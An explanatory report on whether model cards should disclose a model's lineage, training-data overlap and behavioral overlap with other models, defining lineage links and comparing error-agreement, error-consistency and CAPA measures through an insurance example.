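# Should Model Cards Disclose a Model's Lineage and Its Behavioral Overlap with Other Models?

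## Model cards, and what they leave out about other models

A model card is the document a developer publishes with an AI model to describe how the model was made, what it is for, how it scored on tests and where it falls short. Researchers proposed the format in 2018, when a typical card covered one model doing one narrow job. Some products now run on several models from several developers, and the people who build these products have reason to ask how closely the models are related and whether they make the same mistakes.

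A company might use three models to answer customers' questions about insurance claims. The first drafts each answer, the second checks the draft, and the third writes a new answer if the second rejects it. If the company bought the models from three different developers and read all three cards, it would learn the accuracy of each model but not how often all three go wrong on the same question, which is what it would most want to know.

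Suppose each model gets one question in ten wrong. Their cards would look identical whether their errors were independent or fell on the same questions. If the errors are independent, all three models fail together on one question in a thousand. If the errors fall on the same questions, all three fail together on one in ten, and the company gains nothing from the two extra models it paid for.

Some real products work this way, at least in part. In Microsoft Copilot's Researcher agent, OpenAI's GPT drafts a response and Anthropic's Claude reviews it for accuracy, completeness and citation integrity (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft tells users that this review makes the report "more reliable and easier to trust". How much more reliable depends partly on how many of GPT's errors Claude would also make. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* also describes a mode called Model Council,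 which gives several models the same question so their answers can be compared. Agreement among the models is good evidence only if they don't tend to give the same wrong answers.

### What a model card contains

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the format, proposing that developers release "short (one to two page) records" alongside their models. Mitchell and her colleagues were worried about unequal performance. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she and others later documented much higher error rates for darker-skinned women. Buyers of those systems had no document that would have warned them. The proposed card therefore consists mainly of test results broken down by groups of people, and by combinations of groups such as age with gender.

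The proposal has nine sections:

| Section | What the developer fills in |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model, when, which version and type, how they trained it, license, contact |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid |
| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and environments that may change performance |
| Metrics | The performance measures, the decision thresholds and the uncertainty in the results |
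| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them and any processing |
| Training data | The same detail where possible, otherwise a basic outline |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for factors combined |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, possible harms and steps against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps in the testing and advice to users |

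Other models barely figure in this list. The version field is where developers explain how the model differs from its own predecessors. They could mention an earlier model in the training fields, but no prompt asks for one. The paper's two sample cards contain little about other models. The card for a smile detector records that its makers pretrained it for face recognition and then fine-tuned it, but doesn't name the face recognition model that the first stage produced. The card for a classifier of toxic comments compares version 1 with version 5 of the same product, and describes the training data briefly, listing it as proprietary. Mitchell and colleagues allowed for such omissions, writing that the model details section was not a demand to reveal proprietary training techniques, and that a developer bound by a non-disclosure agreement could outline the data instead.

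"Model Cards for Model Reporting" does list "model combination" among the choices a card might inform. Two cards that break down results by the same groups would give a coarse hint of whether the models share weaknesses. The paper's example smile detector wrongly labels older men as smiling far more often than it does other groups. If a second detector had the same weakness, adding it as a check would do little to correct those errors. But the cards would not show whether the two detectors fail on the same photographs, which is what the company with three models needs to know.

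The format was widely adopted in a looser form. Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, displays a card on each model's page. According to its *Model Cards* guide, a card should include a description, intended uses, limits, training details, datasets and test results. One user quoted in the *Appendix* to Hugging Face's 2022 guidebook on model cards likened a card to a "nutrition facts label", while another complained of empty cards.

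### Datasheets and system cards

Datasheets are easy to confuse with model cards. A model card describes one model and may refer to datasheets for the data behind it, while a datasheet describes one dataset, whichever models later learn from it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, as every electronic component does. The proposed questions cover seven topics: the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labeling, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. The idea is still current. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises admitting no training dataset to a registry without a datasheet.

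Datasheets would be of limited help to someone comparing the data behind two models. Gebru and colleagues said they did not intend datasheets for tracking where data came from or for tracking versions. Their electronics analogy is still relevant to the company's problem. They pointed out that a system may behave in ways far removed from the role of any single component, and that a variation too small to matter in one component can have serious consequences for the whole system.

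System cards are the long reports that developers of the most capable models publish at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, runs to more than 200 pages and reports tests in seven areas, including cybersecurity, alignment and model welfare. Training data and process take up less than a page. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data but doesn't name those models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next card in the series, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the training section does not differ meaningfully from those in earlier cards.

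OpenAI's system cards divide their space in much the same way. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has more than 70 pages, and its section on data and training starts on page 6, with the next section starting on page 7. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has one section on data and training, in a long list of sections that are mostly safety and capability evaluations.

System cards do mention other models, mostly to compare scores. Anthropic compares its results with those of earlier Claude models and with figures published by other developers. Total scores show which model got more questions right, but not whether the two models missed the same ones. The Anthropic card does disclose that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards, so a system builder who used one to check the other would be asking the same model twice.

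### How one model comes to descend from another

A large language model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine what text it produces from a given input. Training adjusts these weights. In pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage, the model predicts the next piece of text over an enormous collection of writing, and the training program corrects the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet very good at following instructions. The developer then fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Anthropic describes this order for Fable 5.1, with pretraining first, then post-training and fine-tuning to turn the result into an assistant.

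Pretraining costs so much that many developers start from weights someone else has released. Hugging Face lets them name the base model in the card and lists several ways of building on one. A developer can fine-tune the base model, attach an adapter (a small set of extra weights), store the same weights at lower precision to save memory, or merge the weights of several models. In each case, the newer model retains much of the older one.

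A model can also shape another without passing on any weights. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs. A developer may also use a model to write synthetic training data, such as practice problems or sample conversations, or to score another model's answers during training, so that the second model learns to give answers that the first scores highly. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counts all of these as upstream influence and calls their omission from model cards a "hidden heritage problem". Someone who builds on a model with such a card cannot tell whether, for example, its habits of refusing requests come from its own developer or from an upstream model.

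The company's three models could be related in both ways. Suppose Developer A pretrained the drafting model from scratch. Developer B downloaded A's weights and fine-tuned them into the checking model. Developer C did not use A's weights but bought a million of the drafting model's answers and trained the fallback model on them. The company sees three names from three developers, but the checking and fallback models both derive from A's model. If A's model learned a false claim about insurance law in pretraining, that error can reach the checking model through the weights and the fallback model through the answers. If C's model card asks only for a base model, C can fill it in truthfully without mentioning A.

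### Lineage, data overlap and behavioral overlap

A fuller card could tell the company three further things about a model.

**Lineage** is the record of which earlier models a developer made a model from, and by what step. For example, the distilled models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, have two kinds of ancestor. DeepSeek's own model was the teacher, and base models from other developers provided the starting weights. The legal terms reflect this mixed ancestry. Chae and colleagues note that the distilled models carry both a permissive MIT license and the license terms of the original base models. A full lineage entry would name the teacher, the base model, and the step that links each to the new model.

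**Data overlap** is the share of training data that two models have in common. Anthropic lists publicly available information from the internet among its sources for Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) does the same for GPT-5.2. The two models very probably learned from many of the same web pages, but readers can't tell from those descriptions whether the shared portion is a tenth of the data or most of it.

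**Behavioral overlap** is the degree to which two models give the same answers, especially the same wrong answers, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a test question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Because the models shared so many errors, voting could correct few of them. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

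Buying from different developers is a reasonable first step for the company, but it gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. However, in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

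Lineage and data overlap concern how developers made their models. A model's lineage is fixed once its developer finishes training it. Data overlap is a comparison between two models, but each developer could publish a list of the datasets it used, and that list would stay current unless the developer trained the model further.

Behavioral overlap is a relation between finished models, and new models keep coming out. Anthropic dated its Fable 5.1 card September 1, 2026. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra followed two days later and its card for GPT-6.2 in November, so a table of overlaps in Anthropic's card would have lacked both. The number of comparisons also grows much faster than the number of models. The 500 popular models whose cards Chae and colleagues examined would make 124,750 pairs. Measured overlap also depends on the test, because two models that share most of their mistakes in Colombian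 law may share few in arithmetic.

### Who would disclose what, and to whom

The three kinds of information also come from different sources. Only the developer can give a full account of a model's lineage and training data, although outsiders can sometimes infer part of it. Anyone who can put the same questions to both models can measure their behavioral overlap, so an independent tester could publish it, or the company could measure it on its own insurance questions. A developer might disclose the information to the public, only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, or only to a regulator.

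Someone could therefore consistently want lineage on every public card and think a card is the wrong place for behavioral overlap. The two kinds of information raise separate questions. Should developers disclose which models and data they used to make a model? Should they or somebody else report how often that model makes the same mistakes as other named models? Should each kind of information go to everyone, to system builders, or only to regulators? Should developers choose whether to disclose it, or should the law require them to?

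## What counts as a model's lineage

Developers can't disclose lineage consistently until they agree which earlier models belong in it, and researchers use the word differently. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) limits it to fine-tuning. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) proposed a map of public models in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that also includes compressed and merged models, but every link on their map represents a change to a model's weights. Under either definition, the insurance company's fallback model has no link to its drafting model, because Developer C used the drafting model's answers but not its weights.

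A map that shows this connection needs to include datasets as well as models. *OpenDataArena* (2025) treats the ancestry of training datasets as a graph, where each point is a dataset and each link means that one dataset inherits from another. *Tracing the Roots* (2026) also labels each link with how one dataset was derived from the other.

A broader definition treats a model's lineage as a directed graph of models and datasets. Each link runs from something a developer used to something the developer made with it. A parent is one link back, and an ancestor is any number of links back. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), which covers only fine-tuning, every model except the original has exactly one parent, so the graph is a tree. Under the broader definition, a model can have many parents.

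### What passes along each link

The parent contributes its weights, its outputs or its judgments, depending on the link.

| Link | What the developer does | What passes along it |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further on new data | Weights, which the training then changes |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the base model as it was | Weights, unchanged |
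| Quantization | Stores the weights with fewer bits each | Weights, rounded |
| Merging | Combines the weights of several models mathematically | Weights from every parent |
| Distillation | Trains a student on a teacher's answers | Outputs |
| Synthetic data | Has a model write new training examples | Outputs |
| Ratings | Uses a model's scores to reward answers or select data | Judgments |

Of the ways a model can inherit weights, merging most often gives it several parents. The map in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang et al., 2026) shows a Google vision model and a Qwen language model among the parents of NVIDIA's Eagle2.5-8B.

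Distillation and synthetic data generation both train a student model on another model's outputs, but they differ in where the questions come from. In the kind of distillation *Tracing the Roots* describes, a stronger teacher model writes long worked answers to existing questions. In synthetic generation, a model uses existing examples to write both new questions and new answers, so it also influences which topics the student is trained on.

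Ratings are the easiest link to overlook, because the student may never train on any text the rating model wrote. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, to score answers during training. Ratings can also determine which text a model trains on. FineWeb-Edu is a public dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens (word pieces) from web pages that a small classifier labeled educational. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), the dataset's makers trained that classifier on ratings by Meta's Llama 3, so any model pretrained on FineWeb-Edu learns from pages that Llama 3's ratings helped select.

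One dataset can involve both model outputs and model ratings. *GneissWeb* (2025) used a Mixtral model to score 600,000 documents from 1 to 5 for educational quality. It then trained a filter with 10,000 high-scoring documents and 190,000 documents written by another Mixtral model as positive examples, and 200,000 low-scoring documents as negative examples. Using a model's ratings can also create license issues, which is why *Nemotron-CC* (2024) left the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which was trained on Llama 3's ratings, out of its final set of filters.

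Hugging Face has labels for the four weight links but none for distillation, synthetic data or ratings. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker) found 1,416 cases of a model entered in the field for training datasets. Some may be mistakes, but in others the developer may have trained on that model's outputs and had no better place to record it. The difference between fine-tuning a model and training on its outputs matters for compliance, since Meta's Llama 3 license allowed fine-tuning but prohibited using the model's outputs to train a competitor.

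### Hard cases

A reasonable test of lineage is whether anything from the earlier model helped determine the new model's weights. This test is easy to apply in some cases but hard in others.

A model that only grades a finished model's test answers isn't its ancestor, because nothing passes from the grader to the finished model. But if a developer trains five versions and releases the one with the best grade, the grades help determine which weights are released. Either way, the card should name the grader next to the score. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judge models' scores favored student models trained on data from related models. The average bias score was 23.6% when the judge had generated the data, 8.9% when a different model from the same series had, and 2.8% when the data came from another series in the same family.

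**Chatbot text in a web crawl.** DeepSeek reports that it pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base on web pages and e-books without deliberately adding synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the base model may have learned from those answers indirectly. Counting OpenAI's models as parents on that basis would put them in the ancestry of almost any model trained on recent web pages, and developers usually couldn't tell which model wrote which page. An estimate of how much of the crawl is chatbot text, in the card's description of the training data, would be more useful than a list of guessed parents.

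**Data from outside providers.** Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as saying that it licenses proprietary datasets from outside providers. Suppose a provider sells a developer 100,000 expert answers without mentioning that a model wrote half of them. That model is a parent, but the developer may not know about it. If developers had to report only what they know, they would have a reason not to ask. It would be better to require them to ask each provider whether a model wrote any of the data and to report the reply, including a refusal to answer.

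DeepSeek made R1 partly from the outputs of an earlier model, R1-Zero. People rewrote R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more of it in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on this material before continuing R1's training. It later trained smaller models on R1's answers, so R1-Zero is their grandparent. Grandparents can matter because, as *Preference Leakage* found, a judge's preferences could pass to a new student through the model that wrote the student's training data.

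A card could list only direct parents if every parent had its own card, since readers could then trace the lineage from card to card, but a single missing card would stop them. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* assumes that the collection contains every intermediate model. That assumption is convenient for an algorithm, but a disclosure rule shouldn't rely on it. Where a parent has no public card, the developer should also list that parent's own parents.

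When a developer distills a model from an unreleased teacher, the developer knows the lineage, but "we distilled this from an internal model" gives outsiders nothing to look up or test. A fixed label for the teacher would help a little. If two cards from the same developer both name "internal teacher 7", a system builder learns that the two models share a teacher, and the developer reveals almost nothing else. Not every saved version of a model should need its own label. A disclosure rule could treat a training run as one model unless the developer releases an intermediate version or trains another model on that version's outputs, although Horwitz and colleagues treat each moment in training as a possible point on their map.

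The company's checking and fallback models have a common ancestor, Developer A's model, but their cards wouldn't mention each other. The company would have to compare the two lists of ancestors and spot that model on both, which requires unambiguous names. Stalnaker counted 16,477 cases in which developers named a base model without its owner. One popular name, "roberta-base", belonged to 39 models besides the well-known one.

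### Where a disclosure rule could draw the line

| Models the card must name | What the rule misses |
|---|---|
| Sources of weights | Teachers, writers of synthetic data and models that supplied ratings |
| Sources of weights and of outputs the developer chose to train on | Models that only rated answers or selected data |
| Sources of weights, chosen outputs and ratings used in training | Chatbot text in web crawls, and models that vendors concealed |
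| Every model whose text or ratings reached the training data by any route | Nothing in principle, but developers couldn't compile the list |

A rule limited to weights would be the easiest to follow, and Hugging Face already has the fields for it, but it would miss Developer C's use of A's answers. The rule covering weights, chosen outputs and ratings looks like the best of the four. Someone on the developer's staff decided to use each model or dataset it covers, so the developer should have a record of it.

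The lists needn't be very long if datasets have their own documentation. A developer that pretrains on FineWeb-Edu could name only the dataset and rely on its documentation to name Llama 3.

### Data overlap

If datasets count as ancestors, most language models share an ancestor, Common Crawl, which is a public archive of web pages. Data overlap is a matter of degree, so it is better to measure it separately from lineage.

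The simplest way to measure overlap between two training collections is to look for identical documents or web addresses. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) did this for several public collections. Exact matching misses copies that differ slightly, for example because one developer removed the page headers. The study found no documents from two collections of academic papers in any other collection, though it said some of the same papers were likely there.

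Matching short sequences of words catches more of these copies. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, split each document into overlapping sequences called shingles. With three-word shingles, "the policy covers water damage" becomes "the policy covers", "policy covers water" and "covers water damage". If another document has "fire" in place of "water", the two share only the first shingle. Writing A and B for the two sets of shingles, Broder defined two measures:

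- resemblance = (shingles in both A and B) ÷ (distinct shingles in A or B)
- containment of A in B = (shingles in both A and B) ÷ (shingles in A)

The two insurance sentences have a resemblance of 1/5, or 20%, and each has a containment of 1/3 in the other.

Comparing the full text of every pair of documents in a web-sized collection would take far too long, so researchers compare fingerprints instead. A hash function turns each shingle into an effectively random number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each document. The probability that two documents have the same smallest number equals their resemblance. Researchers repeat this with many hash functions and estimate the resemblance from the share of matches, which they can count without the original text.

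*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) applied this method to Arabic, Turkish and Hindi web collections, using five-character shingles and 112 numbers per document. It divided the numbers into 14 groups of eight, compared two documents only if all eight numbers matched in at least one group, and counted a pair as near-duplicates if its estimated resemblance was above 80%. With these settings, a pair whose true resemblance is exactly 80% has about a 92% chance of being compared, so the method misses some copies. More than 40% of the tokens across the major Arabic collections were duplicates between sources.

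The percentage overlap between two collections of different sizes depends on which collection it is measured against. Suppose one developer trained on 100 million documents and another on 400 million, with 80 million documents in common. The overlap is 80% of the smaller collection but only 20% of the larger one. Broder's resemblance formula, applied to whole documents, gives 80 million out of 420 million distinct documents, or 19%. Reporting only the 20% figure on a card would suggest that the two models learned from mostly different text, even though the larger collection contains most of the smaller one. Cards should give either the number of shared documents and the size of each collection, or the overlap as a percentage of each collection.

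Knowing that two models were both trained on Common Crawl tells a reader little about any of these numbers, because developers discard most of what they download and use different filters to do it. *Nemotron-CC* compared two popular quality filters on the same Common Crawl snapshot. Together they selected about 11.4 million documents, but only 10.1% of those passed both filters. These shared documents made up about 22% of one filter's selection and 16% of the other's. Two developers could therefore truthfully describe their data as "filtered Common Crawl" even if they trained on mostly different pages. Datasets with different names can also contain many of the same documents. *What's In My Big Data?* found that half of the unique documents in RedPajama, a public training collection, came from another called C4.

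Two developers must share some information to calculate how much their training data overlaps. They could exchange their documents, give them to a third party, or exchange fingerprints made with the same hash functions. Fingerprints hide the text from people who don't already have it, but anyone who has a passage can test whether it is in the collection. *Data Portraits* (2023) built a compact hashed record of the Pile, a public training collection, so that outsiders could run such tests. It found signs that the Pile included files from the Linguistic Data Consortium, whose licenses typically forbid redistribution. A developer worried about copyright claims therefore has a reason to keep such a record private.

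### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face has enough declared links between models to show lineage on a large scale. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the metadata of 1.86 million models and built family trees by treating any base model named in a model's tags as its parent. One tree starts with an IBM Granite model and contains 147 models over five generations. The IBM model has 18 children, but only two of them have children of their own.

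Most fine-tuning chains are short. Laufer and colleagues found 191,072 fine-tuning links, and only about a fifth of the resulting models had a recorded grandparent. Some chains that include other kinds of link run to nearly 40 generations, but one person can create most of a very long chain. The longest that Stalnaker found among 760,460 models had 40 members, 39 of them made by a single user and named in sequence from "39-layer" down to "1-layer".

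The network has kept growing. In February 2026, Wei and colleagues found usable links for about 750,000 of 2.56 million models, or 29%. After cleaning, their network included 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantized models and 14,455 merges. Its largest connected group held 43.7% of the models, including BERT, GPT-2 and Qwen1.5-7B. Two models in the same group don't necessarily share an ancestor, because a single merge connects the families of all its parents. A system builder would need to check for a common ancestor.

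Derived models often differ from their parents. Laufer and colleagues found that the license changed in 15% of the parent-child pairs they could compare, often to a more permissive one, which may breach the parent's terms. The declared task changed in 23%. Derived models also tended to list fewer languages, with a strong drift toward English, and their cards were about half as long as their parents'. About 30% of derived models had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". A buyer may therefore learn less from the newest model's card than from its parent's.

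Siblings, which are models fine-tuned from the same parent, had metadata that was more similar to each other's than to their parent's. This suggests that people who fine-tune the same model tend to change it in similar ways. But the comparison used only the text of the metadata, such as tags for license, language and task, so it doesn't show whether siblings give the same answers or make the same mistakes.

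All of these trees depend on what developers chose to declare, and the declarations contain errors. Stalnaker found 675 models listed as their own base model. Such errors persist because a model runs just as well with a wrong card, whereas a program with a wrong list of required software may fail to install. Many records are also vague. In *Visible but Not Yet Curatable* (Lu, Qian and Jin, 2026), experts audited 200 records of compact or derived models and found evidence pointing to a family of models in 79% of cases but to one specific parent in only 28%.

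Some related models appear in different trees even when every declaration is correct. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B come from the same developer and series, but each is listed as a base model, so Laufer and colleagues had to count them as separate families.

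## How behavioral overlap between models is measured

The simplest way to compare two models is to count how often they agree, but two accurate models agree often even if they have nothing in common. Suppose the insurance company gives its drafting and checking models the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and each gets 90% right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so their results would match on 82% by chance. Two models that are each right half the time would match on only 50% by chance. Ranking pairs of models by raw agreement would therefore largely rank them by accuracy.

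Counting only shared errors creates the opposite problem. *HalluScore* (2026) compared how often pairs of models gave false answers to the same questions. Models that made more errors tended to overlap more with the others, while GPT-5's overlap with most models was often below 35%. Some of that difference would arise by chance, because a model that makes more errors is more likely to get the same questions wrong as another model.

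Suppose the company's questions have four options each, and the two models produce these results:

| Result | Questions | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 860 | 810 |
| Only the drafting model right | 40 | 90 |
| Only the checking model right | 40 | 90 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 45 | 3.3 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 15 | 6.7 |

Both models get the same 60 questions wrong, six times as many as we would expect if their errors were independent. Researchers have three main ways to turn such counts into a score.

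### Error agreement rate

The measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* uses only the questions that both models get wrong:

- error agreement rate = (questions where both give the same wrong answer) ÷ (questions where both are wrong)

For the company's models, this is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. If both models picked at random among the three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. With *k* options, this chance rate is 1/(*k* − 1). For a test that mixes different numbers of options, it is the average of that fraction over all questions. On one leaderboard, where more than 80% of the questions had ten options, the chance rate was 0.127. A score of 0.4 would be well above chance on that leaderboard but only slightly above it on a four-option test.

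The error agreement rate leaves out every question that either model got right, so shared correct answers can't inflate it. But it doesn't measure how often the models fail together. If both were wrong on only 20 questions and gave the same answer on 15 of them, the rate would still be 0.75.

The one-third baseline also assumes that models spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects a flat baseline because models favor some positions in the list. If two models each picked the first wrong option in 60% of their errors and the second and third in 20% each, they would choose the same wrong answer by chance on 44% of the questions they both missed. The paper calculates its baseline by keeping each model's mix of wrong answers and shuffling which questions they belong to.

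### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to compare image classifiers with each other and with people. It applies Cohen's kappa, a standard score for agreement between two raters, to whether each answer is right or wrong:

- error consistency = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) ÷ (1 − *c*_exp)
- *c*_obs = the observed share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong
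- *c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), the share expected by chance, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' accuracies

The company's models have a *c*_obs of 0.92 and a *c*_exp of 0.82, so their error consistency is 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56. A score of 0 means the models match as often as they would by chance, and 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions. A negative score means they tend to fail on different questions.

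Error consistency depends on how often the models fail together, but not on which wrong answers they give. If the company's models had given different answers on all 60 of their shared failures, the score would still be 0.56. That would be a much better result for the company, since a disagreement shows that at least one model is wrong. The choice of wrong answer also helps measure a model's ability. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, analyzed 189 models on 31,554 questions and found that taking this choice into account roughly doubled the information each question provided.

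Unequal accuracy limits how high error consistency can go. If the drafting model were 90% accurate and the checking model 70%, the checking model could get every one of the drafting model's errors wrong, and error consistency would still be only 0.41. The company might read that as moderate overlap, even though the checking model would catch none of the drafting model's errors. A more useful number for this purpose is the share of the drafting model's errors that the checking model also gets wrong. In the main example, it is 60 out of 100.

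### CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency in two ways. Their score, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), counts different wrong answers as disagreement, and it can use the probability that each model assigns to every option. The overall formula is the same, but both terms change:

- CAPA = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) ÷ (1 − *c*_exp)
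- *c*_obs = the average over all questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*)*p*₂(*o*), where *p*₁(*o*) and *p*₂(*o*) are the probabilities the two models assign to option *o*, and Σ adds up the products for all the options
- *c*_exp = *m*₁*m*₂ + (1 − *m*₁)(1 − *m*₂)*w*, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average probabilities the models assign to the correct option, and *w* is the average of 1/(*k* − 1) over all the questions, with *k* the number of options

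When the probabilities aren't available, researchers can assign 1 to the option a model chose and 0 to the rest. Then *c*_obs is the share of questions on which the models give the same answer, which is 0.86 + 0.045, or 0.905. The chance figure is 0.81 + 0.01 × ⅓, or about 0.813. CAPA is therefore 0.092 ÷ 0.187, or about 0.49. On questions with two options, this version gives the same result as error consistency, because each question has only one wrong answer.

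The three scores can rank the same pairs very differently. In each row below, both models are 90% accurate on 1,000 four-option questions:

| Pair | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Error agreement | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| The company's models | 60 | 45 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Fewer shared failures | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
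| Shared failures, never the same answer | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

Using probabilities can change the result a lot. In an example from Goel and colleagues, two models answer two questions, each with two options. One model gives option A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both choose A each time and are right once and wrong once. Their error consistency is the maximum of 1, but their CAPA is only 0.21 because they differ in confidence and neither is certain.

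CAPA can therefore be 0 even when two models are identical. Suppose a model assigns 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of three wrong ones on every question. Compared with an identical copy of itself, its *c*_obs and *c*_exp are both 0.52, so CAPA is 0. The formula treats each answer as a random draw from the model's probabilities, and two draws can differ even when the models are the same. This suits a product that samples its answers at random, but the all-or-nothing version is a better measure for a product that always uses the most probable answer.

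### Hard questions make unrelated models look alike

Error consistency and CAPA both compare models with hypothetical ones whose errors fall at random across the test. But real tests contain some questions that are hard for almost every model. Suppose a sixth of the company's questions are hard, and each of two models independently gets 60% of those wrong and all the others right. Each model would be 90% accurate, and both would be wrong on the same 6% of the questions. Their error consistency would be 0.56, as in the main example, even though all they had in common was which questions were hard for them.

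Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much difficulty matters in practice. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each question together. In their version, the probability that model *j* is right on item *i* is:

- P(right) = Φ(*a*ᵢ*θ*ⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

Here *θ*ⱼ is the model's ability, *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is, and *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. The researchers subtracted this predicted probability from each actual result, then checked whether the remainders were correlated between models. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so the method also accounted for wrong options that many models tend to choose.

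They applied this to 72 models on 14,042 questions and to 451 models on 11,994 harder ones. When they included difficulty, the correlations between models shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, but they were checking whether difficulty explained a trend in their scores, a narrower question than how much difficulty raises the scores overall.

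Jo and colleagues' method has to estimate question difficulty from the models' own answers, so they don't conclude that the models are independent. If every model has the same blind spot, the method classifies the affected questions as hard and doesn't count the shared errors as overlap. When the researchers analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation among them. Correlation among the OpenAI models appeared as they added models from other developers. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, leaving no excess correlation.

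They recommend that evaluators choose a varied set of models and questions, justify several reasonable baselines in advance, and report whether the result holds under all of them. The most useful baseline depends on the purpose. The insurance company wants to know how often both of its models will be wrong, and a shared failure costs it just as much when the question is hard, so it should keep the 6% figure without adjusting for difficulty. A researcher who wants to use overlap as evidence of shared lineage needs to adjust for difficulty, since unrelated models also fail on hard questions.

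### Faulty answer keys, answer letters and prompts

A mistake in the answer key can make two correct answers look like a shared error. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of the company's questions (2%), and both models gave the correct answer to each. Those 20 would be among the 45 questions with matching "wrong" answers. Correcting the key would lower the error agreement rate from 0.75 to 0.63, error consistency from 0.56 to 0.46, and CAPA from 0.49 to 0.37.

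Models' answers can help find mistakes in a benchmark's answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the answers of a panel of models to look for faulty items. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* describes a question where the listed answer is B and all four models in the study chose D. The key could be wrong, or all four models could have made the same error, and their answers alone don't show which. Deleting every such question would remove the clearest shared errors from the test, so someone who knows the subject needs to check these questions.

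Errors in the answer key don't always account for much of the overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) flagged 5.5% of its questions as possible answer-key errors. Removing those questions changed the average error that models shared on each question by only 5.3%.

A preference for certain answer letters can also look like shared ignorance. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, gave 24 models 500 multiple-choice questions. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B, answered "A" in 81% of its replies. Ali then rotated the options so that each correct answer appeared once at every letter. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in the models' right and wrong answers followed the letter of the correct answer and had little to do with the question. Most of that pattern depended on Llama-3.2-1B.

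Ali's remedy is to count a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all four rotations. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference would get credit for at most one question in 256 on average. The drawback is that every model has to take the whole test four times.

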